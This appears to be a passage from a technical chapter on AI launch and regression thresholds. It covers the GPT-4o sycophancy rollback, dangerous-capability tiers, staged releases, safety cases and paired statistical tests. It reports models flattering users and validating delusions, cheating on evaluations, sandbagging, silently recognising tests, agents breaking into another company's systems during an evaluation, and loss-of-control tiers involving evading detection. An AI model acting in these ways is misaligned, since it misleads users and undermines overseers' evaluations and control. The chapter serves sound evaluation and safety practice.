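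Maiorano also compared the automated verdicts with human ones. Two people and a stronger Gemini model judged 60 answers without seeing the system's verdicts, which were 20 fails and 40 passes. The two people agreed with each other on 83% of the answers, but with the system on only 67% and 63%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.17 between the system and one person and 0.00 between the system and the other.

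Much of this disagreement arises because the system had failed 16 of the 20 answers for being slow, which nobody can tell by reading them. Maiorano concludes that the gate and the readers detect different kinds of failure. But the Gemini judge also rejected nine of the 40 answers that the system had passed, for faults such as invented product features and text that broke off early. If the judge was right and those 40 answers were typical, the assistant's average task success was about 76%, which is below the bar, instead of 98%. Forty answers are too few to establish that, and the judge makes mistakes. Still, a team using a gate like this should check a sample of passes by hand before trusting the margin above the bar.

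### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a much more elaborate review process in April 2025, but it still released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that it had to withdraw within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and tried to please them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected examples that users reported. In one, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied with praise.

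Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model to get a feel for its behaviour, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions and usage with those of other users.

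The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles discouraged it and researchers at the company were studying related problems. OpenAI had to choose between the measurements and the testers' impressions, and released the update because users had responded well.

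The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone by Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

According to OpenAI, several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model more sycophantic. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The training may therefore have pushed the model towards answers that users rated highly, and the A/B test, which relied partly on the same ratings, then showed that users rated them highly. A larger A/B test would have had the same bias.

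Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned about sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*, says the team responsible for the model's behaviour warned that this version was sycophantic. In that account, the version had won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and management released it to improve engagement. In both accounts, the testers could raise a concern but had no formal power to stop the release.

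Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. That seems right, although giving every tester a veto would also stop many good updates. A compromise is to apply the cost rule from the previous section. With the retailer's cost ratio of 1 to 19, OpenAI should have held the update if the testers had more than a 5% chance of being right. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the real ratio may have been higher. During the hold, the testers could have picked out the conversations that bothered them, and engineers could have run similar ones on both versions. That would probably have taken a few days and given OpenAI a measurement instead of a vague impression.

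### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it promised to explain even subtle updates and their known limitations in future.

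Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included a sycophancy score, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These results from real traffic are more convincing than the scores, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal, and a model can learn to do well on a score without improving as much elsewhere.

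The same document shows how much launch decisions still depend on human judgement. The main GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories of prohibited content, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI released it anyway and promised improvements. For sexual exploitation, researchers had read the outputs and judged the violations to be of low severity, which is a reasonable way to resolve a warning. For threatening hate speech, OpenAI pointed out that another of its models performed similarly, which shows that the company had accepted this level before but not that the level was acceptable.

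OpenAI has since added tests of other behaviour that users might like but that could harm them. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update, includes a new test for emotional reliance on the model. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations. By August 2026 it was publishing safety results for an update to an existing model, in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, with tests for mental health and for users under 18. OpenAI runs the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use, and the capability tests at the highest. Other companies could usefully copy this, since a safety result from a setting that few people use is weak evidence for a launch decision.

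These documents show that OpenAI now measures sycophancy, the fault it missed, but outsiders can't easily tell what result would stop a release. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief criticized OpenAI for disclosing neither its internal release benchmarks nor the thresholds, and said nobody outside the company had verified its fixes. The sycophancy results for GPT-5, published a week later, compared it with GPT-4o but gave no maximum acceptable score. GPT-4o was also fairly easy to beat. It still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026).

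### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users, checks the results, and then expands the release or restores the old version. Each expansion is another launch decision with its own thresholds. The company learns from real requests, and a fault that the earlier tests missed affects fewer people.

The retailer could start by sending 1% of conversations, or 200 a day, to the refund agent. Suppose the agent makes unauthorised refunds in 0.3% of conversations, the highest rate consistent with a test of 1,000 cases that found none. Over five days, the retailer would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unauthorised refund and should expect about three. A full release would produce about 300 in the same time.

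If those five days are clean, the retailer can move to 10%, or 2,000 conversations a day. Three more clean days would provide 6,000 conversations, enough to support the limit of ten unauthorised refunds a day. Reaching 6,000 at the 1% stage would have taken a month. The retailer should set the length of each stage in advance, based on the number of conversations it needs. It should also choose the conversations at random and compare them with those the old system handles on the same days, because a sale or a delivery strike could change the results for both.

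A small release stage works well for faults that are frequent and quick to recognise. It works less well for harm that builds up slowly or depends on one customer telling others about a trick. It also fails when the company watches the wrong measurement. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect the first stage of a staged release, and the sycophantic update passed it. OpenAI then expanded the update to everyone in only two days, and the problem became clear two days later. A slower expansion would have exposed fewer people, but only if OpenAI had treated complaints as a reason to stop rather than just counting approving users.

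Companies can also choose the first users deliberately. Volunteers for an early trial may give detailed feedback, but they are probably more enthusiastic than ordinary users. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* announced a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government, with general availability planned for the following weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar rollout in September, with access going first to some organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users over the next few days. Restricting a powerful model to known partners reduces the risk of misuse while the company gathers evidence. However, it reveals much less about how the public will use the model, so the first public stage still needs its own thresholds.

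## Launch thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs a separate launch threshold, however well it does its ordinary work. The developer of a very capable model has to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards will stop people from using it, whereas the retailer has to show that its refund agent can do its task. The developer can't count catastrophes the way the retailer counts bad refunds, so it needs a longer chain of reasoning.

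Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its model to attack hospitals. The table shows the chain, with invented figures.

| Step | What the developer decides | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | How much harm it will accept, and how likely | The model may add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people |
| Threat scenario | Who could cause that harm with the model, and how | A small criminal group finds an unknown flaw in hospital software and shuts down intensive care |
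| Capability threshold | What the model would have to be able to do | Find and exploit such flaws without an expert's help |
| Indicator evaluation | Which cheaper test would give a warning | The model exploits 30% of the recently disclosed flaws in a test set |
| Safeguards | What it must have in place after a warning | Refusals, monitoring and restricted access |
| Decision | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Release, release with restrictions, or hold |

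In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards weren't in place.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, while a capability threshold describes something a model can do. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that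 they should also define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds.

Under this method, the developer sets the tolerable risk, maps the routes by which a model could lead to harm, and then looks for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. In the hospital example, suppose five criminal groups a year would seriously attempt the attack. The model can then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000 without exceeding the limit. If safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, the maximum increase is 1 in 5,000. Experts would then have to judge which capabilities would raise a group's chance of success by that much.

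Without a shared unit of harm, a developer might tolerate a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens without noticing. Setting the limit before an expensive model exists also makes it harder to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds too strict, for example when attackers have no access to the model or society has other defences.

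The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. If the number of groups could be anywhere from one to fifty, the permitted increase ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500,000, and the effect of the model's help on each group is even harder to estimate. Developers also have an incentive to estimate low. And choosing a limit requires value judgments, such as how far the benefits of a general-purpose technology can justify a small chance of mass deaths.

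Koessler and colleagues accept these objections and conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They think companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve, and that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is tolerable. This seems right. Even poor risk estimates can show that two capability thresholds are very inconsistent, as long as the estimates have similar errors, but they can't show that either threshold is safe.

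They also discuss compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. Compute is easy to measure early but only loosely related to danger, so they recommend it only as a first filter.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a severity level for catastrophic risks but no maximum probability. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company complies with Californian and European law. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI weighs scale and likelihood case by case and promises to keep the remaining risk at "acceptable levels".

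### What a low score can rule out

Developers can't test for a dangerous capability by giving the model to a criminal group, so they rely on indicator evaluations, which are cheaper tests of abilities that the dangerous one would require. For example, exploiting a software flaw that someone has already described is easier than finding and exploiting an unknown one. A model that can't do the easier task almost certainly can't do the harder one, so a low score can rule the capability out. A high score only shows that the developer has to look more closely, because the model may still fail at the harder task.

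Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. Every model with the capability passes the indicator evaluation, and so do 30% of models without it. If the model fails, the developer can rule the capability out. If it passes, the probability rises only to 27%, because most models that pass lack the capability.

OpenAI draws the same distinction in its framework. It decides in advance which scores count as a warning, and follows a warning with slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert red-teaming and third-party tests. It then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups evaluations by the threshold they inform and labels the rest as additional information, so readers can at least see which results were supposed to affect which decision.

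Ruling out a capability depends on getting the model's best performance. In the example above, suppose clumsy prompts or missing tools make a capable model fail the test one time in five. A model that fails the test then still has a 3% chance of having the capability. If a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the earlier rule for weighing these errors sets the threshold for action at 1%. The 3% chance is above that threshold, so the developer couldn't treat the model as safe.

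*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, lists full elicitation among the commitments that recur across companies. Full elicitation means testing a model in a way that doesn't underestimate it. But even careful testers can't try prompts and tools that nobody has invented yet, so OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

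A developer can allow for later improvements by setting the warning threshold below the level it considers dangerous. If experts think a model that can exploit 40% of the hospital flaws would be dangerous, and new tools have typically added ten percentage points to a model's score in the months after release, the threshold should be 30%. If the developer plans to keep training the model between tests, it needs a bigger margin.

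### OpenAI's tiers

The Frontier Governance Framework divides three kinds of risk into tiers.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Help equivalent to public sources, or technical help with known methods | Substantial help to small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
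| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat using connected equipment |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade many kinds of detection | Exceeds the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading control |

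The company considers the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for a model's ability to improve AI. It has no comparable tiers for manipulation of people, which it thinks monitoring after release can address better than testing before release.

In its Tier 2 definition for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI sensibly compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous year's models, each increase in help could look small even as the total grew very large.

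OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* names its levels High and Critical. For cyberattacks, Critical has almost the same definition as Tier 3. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. According to The Decoder's coverage of the framework's April 2025 revision, OpenAI prepares one report on a model's capabilities and another on how well the safeguards work. Crossing the threshold therefore increases the protection a model needs but doesn't automatically prevent its release.

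OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached it. In August 2025, it activated its High safeguards for the reasoning version of GPT-5, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Weighing the harm from each kind of error supports this approach, since missing safeguards might contribute to mass deaths, which would be far worse than the nuisance of unnecessary ones.

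However, false alarms do hinder legitimate work. OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models in November 2026 with tighter restrictions on cybersecurity requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that the company admitted the restrictions would impede some legitimate research into software flaws. The new models were also less useful than their predecessor for permitted security work. If defenders find fewer flaws as a result, excessive caution also harms safety, and the developer should count that harm when weighing false alarms.

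### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows the whole process in use. OpenAI treated its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two other models as High capability for both cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but none of the three reached High for AI self-improvement.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that recent tests and expert assessments meant the company could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Without waiting for a firmer conclusion, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and network controls, paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet them, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent for risky actions. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.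 OpenAI firmly designated Astra as Critical on September 1, more than three weeks after the first safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. The company suspected contamination, meaning the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra ran code of its choosing on the target much more often than Sol did, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

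The 20 flaws are strong evidence about V8 but, like the rewritten complaints in the retailer's test, weak evidence about other programs, because they all come from one program. The expert assessments were closer to the actual threshold. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's protections when someone opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

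OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish against hardened targets. The company's September announcement describes one browser and one operating system, so the designation involved a fair amount of judgement. In later results reported by Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts on an internal test of flaws from the same three months, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But in separate tests by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. GPT-6.2 Astra is still Critical, because the threshold doesn't require a model to defeat every defence. The definition leaves room for two careful teams to disagree about how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI was probably right to resolve the doubt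 in favour of stronger safeguards.

OpenAI released the model on September 3 after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that users were warned the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Red-team thresholds address whether such safeguards hold up against determined attackers.

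### Different lines at different companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds by mid-2024, and Meta followed in February 2025. METR found that such policies share many elements, including plans for when to evaluate and conditions for halting development, but each company manages the risks in its own way.

Anthropic's chemical and biological levels are similar to OpenAI's. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Both appear in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5. The companies differed more on cyberattacks, since Anthropic's scaling policy still had no cyber threshold in April 2026.

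Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets a separate alert threshold below each one. A model that reaches the alert threshold may be close to the critical level, so the alert gives the company time to investigate and prepare safeguards.

Meta's first framework started from catastrophic outcomes and based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to one. That wording suggests a comparison with whatever else is available. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might add little and stay below the threshold. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline would still count the full effect. A baseline that moves as new models are released better measures what one release adds, but if every company used it, each could cite the others' models to justify releasing its own.

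Most capability thresholds are descriptions, but Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a number. The company asks whether its models have produced a sustained twofold acceleration of AI research. This acceleration is hard to measure, so the number isn't necessarily easier to apply than a phrase such as "meaningful help". If a model makes coding ten times faster and coding takes up half of the researchers' time, the other half still takes as long as before, so research overall is only 1.8 times faster, which is below the threshold. If coding takes up 60% of their time, research is 2.2 times faster, which is above it. A modest error in a time survey could therefore reverse the result. Anthropic also can't observe how fast it would work without its models.

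The word "sustained" adds a delay, because the company can confirm the acceleration only after it has lasted for a while. By then, researchers would have been using the model for months. An earlier indicator would help, such as the share of research tasks that the model completes without correction.

This bar matters because the threshold may be fairly close. In November 2026, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* mentioned a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development significantly. The report had raised concerns about how close leading companies were to AI that builds stronger AI by itself. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach its own High threshold for self-improvement. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol was below that threshold.

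### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how a numerical threshold can become unusable. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

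Counting these attempts as failures gives the lowest possible time horizon, counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out gives a figure in between. The three results for Sol differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR didn't consider them robust.

If a developer had set its warning threshold at 40 hours, or one working week, Sol would be well below it under one counting rule and well above it under the others. The developer could then get the decision it preferred from the same results by choosing which rule to use.

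How to score cheating depends on what the developer wants to know. A customer who pays for working software should count cheating as failure. That rule is risky when the purpose is to rule out a dangerous capability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. For that purpose, a developer should compare the highest figure with the threshold. If even that figure is too low to cause concern, the scoring of cheating doesn't affect the conclusion. If the threshold falls between the lowest and highest figures, the test hasn't ruled out the capability, and OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases would treat the threshold as crossed. Developers should decide how to score cheating before testing, and publish the results under more than one rule.

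Evaluators can also reduce the gap by closing the loopholes that allowed cheating and rerunning the affected tasks. But a capable model may find new loopholes, so evaluators will still need a rule for the remaining attempts to cheat.

### Reviews before public release

A dangerous model can cause harm before any customer uses it, because researchers run it during training and employees may then use it for months as a coding assistant. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures.

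By November, OpenAI was describing separate protections for three stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Isolated test environments without live internet access | Containment |
| Internal use | The wider internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Tests of alignment, then close monitoring |
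| Public release | Customers and their tools | Safeguards against misuse, and monitoring at scale |

Moving a model from research to internal use is a launch decision because it gives the model much more access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then relies less on containment and more on alignment, the model's tendency to act as people intend. The company therefore needs evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment evaluations, introduced for Astra, that could block internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model went through a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent. This resembles the retailer's staged release, except that the first users were employees.

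OpenAI also requires safety cases throughout training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It improves on a list of scores because the developer has to state what each score is supposed to prove, and reviewers can look for gaps. The company admits that the process slows releases, and that its safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

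Outside reviewers are beginning to check such claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers by assessing four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

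Each claim addresses a possible weakness in the others. For example, a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if training rewarded the model for hiding its intentions. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. For now, the assessors can test particular claims but are less likely to find problems they weren't asked to investigate.

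### Models that recognise tests

All of these decisions depend on a model behaving in tests as it would in use. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, or it might deliberately score badly to hide an ability (sandbagging). Sandbagging is especially damaging to indicator evaluations, because a low score can no longer rule out a dangerous capability.

Astra's results show why this has become a practical problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July, OpenAI built simulated tests in which a model could attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. OpenAI presented this as evidence of better alignment. Six days after release, it added a warning to Astra's system card that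 an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability elsewhere, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on test recognition. OpenAI had also found that Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers instructed it to. Although this doesn't show that Astra habitually sandbags, a low score from a model with that ability is weaker evidence than low scores used to be.

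On September 29, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The company wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set blocking thresholds for that recognition, The Indian Express reported. Training would stop or change course if recognition exceeded the threshold. The guidelines don't cover internal use or public release, although decisions at those stages rely on the same kinds of evidence.

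A developer could discard safety tests in which the model's written reasoning mentions being tested, and block further training or release whenever the remaining tests are too few to support its safety claim. Suppose a model completes 1,000 tests without a violation, and its reasoning mentions being tested in 400 of them. Under the rule of three, discarding those 400 raises the upper limit on the violation rate from 0.3% to 0.5%.

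But this only works if the model writes down its suspicions. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and reveals less incriminating information there. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests silently, and OpenAI found more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra. He also notes that the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than their predecessors on some biology tests. He doubts that they are Critical in biology, but he is less confident than he would be if he could trust that the tests showed their full ability.

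A blocking threshold could make matters worse if developers met it by training models not to mention tests, since the models might still recognise tests without saying so. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it. Developers can also make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 real coding tasks by OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That difference is less impressive than a score of zero against 56%, but it's probably a better guide to how Astra behaves at work.

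## Regression thresholds

The old version of the refund agent passed 92% of the retailer's 1,000 test cases, and the new version passes 90%. The engineers need to know whether the new version is worse or scored lower by chance, and if it is worse, whether a two-point drop matters. They can settle both questions in advance by setting a regression threshold, the smallest drop in performance from an earlier version that counts as a real deterioration.

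To set a regression threshold, the team chooses a baseline version, measures how much results vary when nothing has changed, and decides on the largest loss it will accept. It then runs the baseline and the new version on the same cases.

### Choosing the baseline

The usual baseline is the version customers are using now, because the new version would replace it. The team should rerun it alongside the new version instead of using its launch score. Since launch, the retailer may have edited some test cases, replaced the grader or moved to different servers, and any of these could shift the score by two points. Luck may also have raised the launch score. If the engineers tried six versions and released the one that scored highest, it would probably score a little lower on a rerun, so an equally good new version would look worse than the current one when compared with the launch score.

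The team also has to decide which changes call for a comparison. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a frozen set of regression cases whenever the model, provider, prompts or ranking of retrieved documents changes, or the documents themselves undergo a major update. Document updates are easy to forget, but if the retailer rewrites its returns policy, the agent may start giving wrong answers even though nobody has changed the agent. The framework checks the outputs for broken requirements, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, and doesn't require identical wording.

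It's worth keeping an older release as a second baseline, because small losses can add up over several releases.

### Variation between runs

Language models choose their words partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't make the results fully repeatable. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result, and that order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling.

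In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, twice on about 25,000 questions with the same settings, and 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or serving software, which in theory shouldn't affect the answers, changed 2.4% to 2.8% of them. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the overall score never moved by more than 0.14 points, but the score on one of the smaller benchmarks moved by half a point. A team that treated every half-point drop as a deterioration would get false alarms from moving to a new server. Models that reason before answering can vary much more. Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work in which supposedly harmless changes moved these models' accuracy by up to 9%.

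In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates two sources of variation. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and data noise arises from the choice of questions in the test. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when both models answered the same questions. Repeated runs reduce prediction noise without requiring new test cases.

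To measure prediction noise, the retailer can run the old version five times and record the result of every case. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that an estimate based only on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual questions. These reruns don't measure data noise, because they all use the same cases. If the old version's score stays within half a point over five runs, the engineers might conclude that a one-point drop is real, even though a different thousand cases would have shown no drop.

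Test conditions should also be the same for both versions. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment, because leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several trials fail together. If the retailer tests the old agent at night and the new one at midday, when the order database is slow, the difference in their scores will partly reflect the database's speed.

### Comparing the same cases

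The two versions of the refund agent took the same 1,000 cases, with these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 875 | 45 |
| Old version fails | 25 | 55 |

The versions agree on 930 cases, which give no information about which version is better. All the evidence is in the other 70. If the versions were equally good, a case whose result changed would be as likely to change for the better as for the worse, and the 70 would split roughly 35 to 35. They actually split 45 to 25. With b cases newly failing and c newly passing, a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 gives:

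- z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For the refund agent, z is 20/√70, or about 2.4. That is above 1.645, the one-sided 5% limit, so the team should treat the drop as real. An exact calculation leads to the same conclusion, with a p-value of about 1.2%. This is the chance that at least 45 of the 70 changes would be for the worse if the versions were equally good.

Suppose the team ignores the pairing and treats the two scores as coming from separate samples. The calculation becomes:

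- z = (0.92 − 0.90) / √(0.92 × 0.08/1,000 + 0.90 × 0.10/1,000)

This gives about 1.6, just under the limit, so the team misses the deterioration. The second, unpaired formula includes the variation between easy and hard cases, which affects both versions and largely cancels out when they are tested on the same cases. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, for typical compressed models, the unpaired formula overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

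Some software for testing agents still makes this mistake. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes its own method, describes a tool called agentrial that runs an agent several times and compares versions with Fisher's exact test. That test assumes separate samples, so on the refund agent's results it would give a p-value of about 7% and raise no alarm.

The paired test can detect very small losses when there are enough cases. Kübler and colleagues applied it to models compressed by storing numbers less precisely, and it detected a loss of 0.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter one. They compared it with two simpler rules. A rule that ignores any drop of up to two points missed both losses. A rule that raises an alarm when at least 5% of answers change caught the first loss but missed the second. It also flagged a compressed model that had changed 8.7%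 of its answers without getting worse, because it counts every changed answer, and many of the changes may be improvements.

A detected drop still needs an explanation. One compressed version of the larger model scored 39 points lower, but it did much better when the researchers ran it with different serving software, so the fault seemed to be mostly in the original software.

Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang calculated that the smallest statistically significant difference on a coding test with 164 questions was 11 points with neither method, 8 points with either one alone, and between 2 and 4 points with both. Wang's rule of thumb for teams that have only the total scores is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For the refund agent, the rule gives 0.86 points, and the actual figure is 0.83. The evidence for the rule comes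 entirely from tests with right and wrong answers, and the rule doesn't account for groups of similar cases.

Cases on which the versions agree add no information, so a team can save money by dropping cases that rarely change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a test with 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose results never changed. The remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the changes that two compressed versions produced. But a badly broken version may fail a case that the agent has always passed, so the retailer should drop cases carefully and keep those about forbidden refunds.

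### "No significant drop" and "no worse than the margin"

Suppose the retailer had tested only 100 cases, with five newly failing and three newly passing. The loss would again be two points, but z would be only 0.7, so the team would report no significant drop. This would be weak reassurance, because the result would also be consistent with a loss of up to 6.6 points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that a non-significant result may mean that two methods are equivalent or that the test was too small to distinguish them.

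If the new version really is two points worse and 7% of results change, a test with 1,000 cases will detect the loss 77% of the time, and a test with 100 cases only 19% of the time. A team that blocks a version only when it finds a significant drop can therefore get most versions this much worse through by using fewer cases.

A non-inferiority test removes this incentive. The team fixes a margin, which is the largest loss it will accept, and the new version passes only if the results rule out a larger loss. With n cases, the approximate 95% upper limit on the loss is:

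- upper limit = (b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

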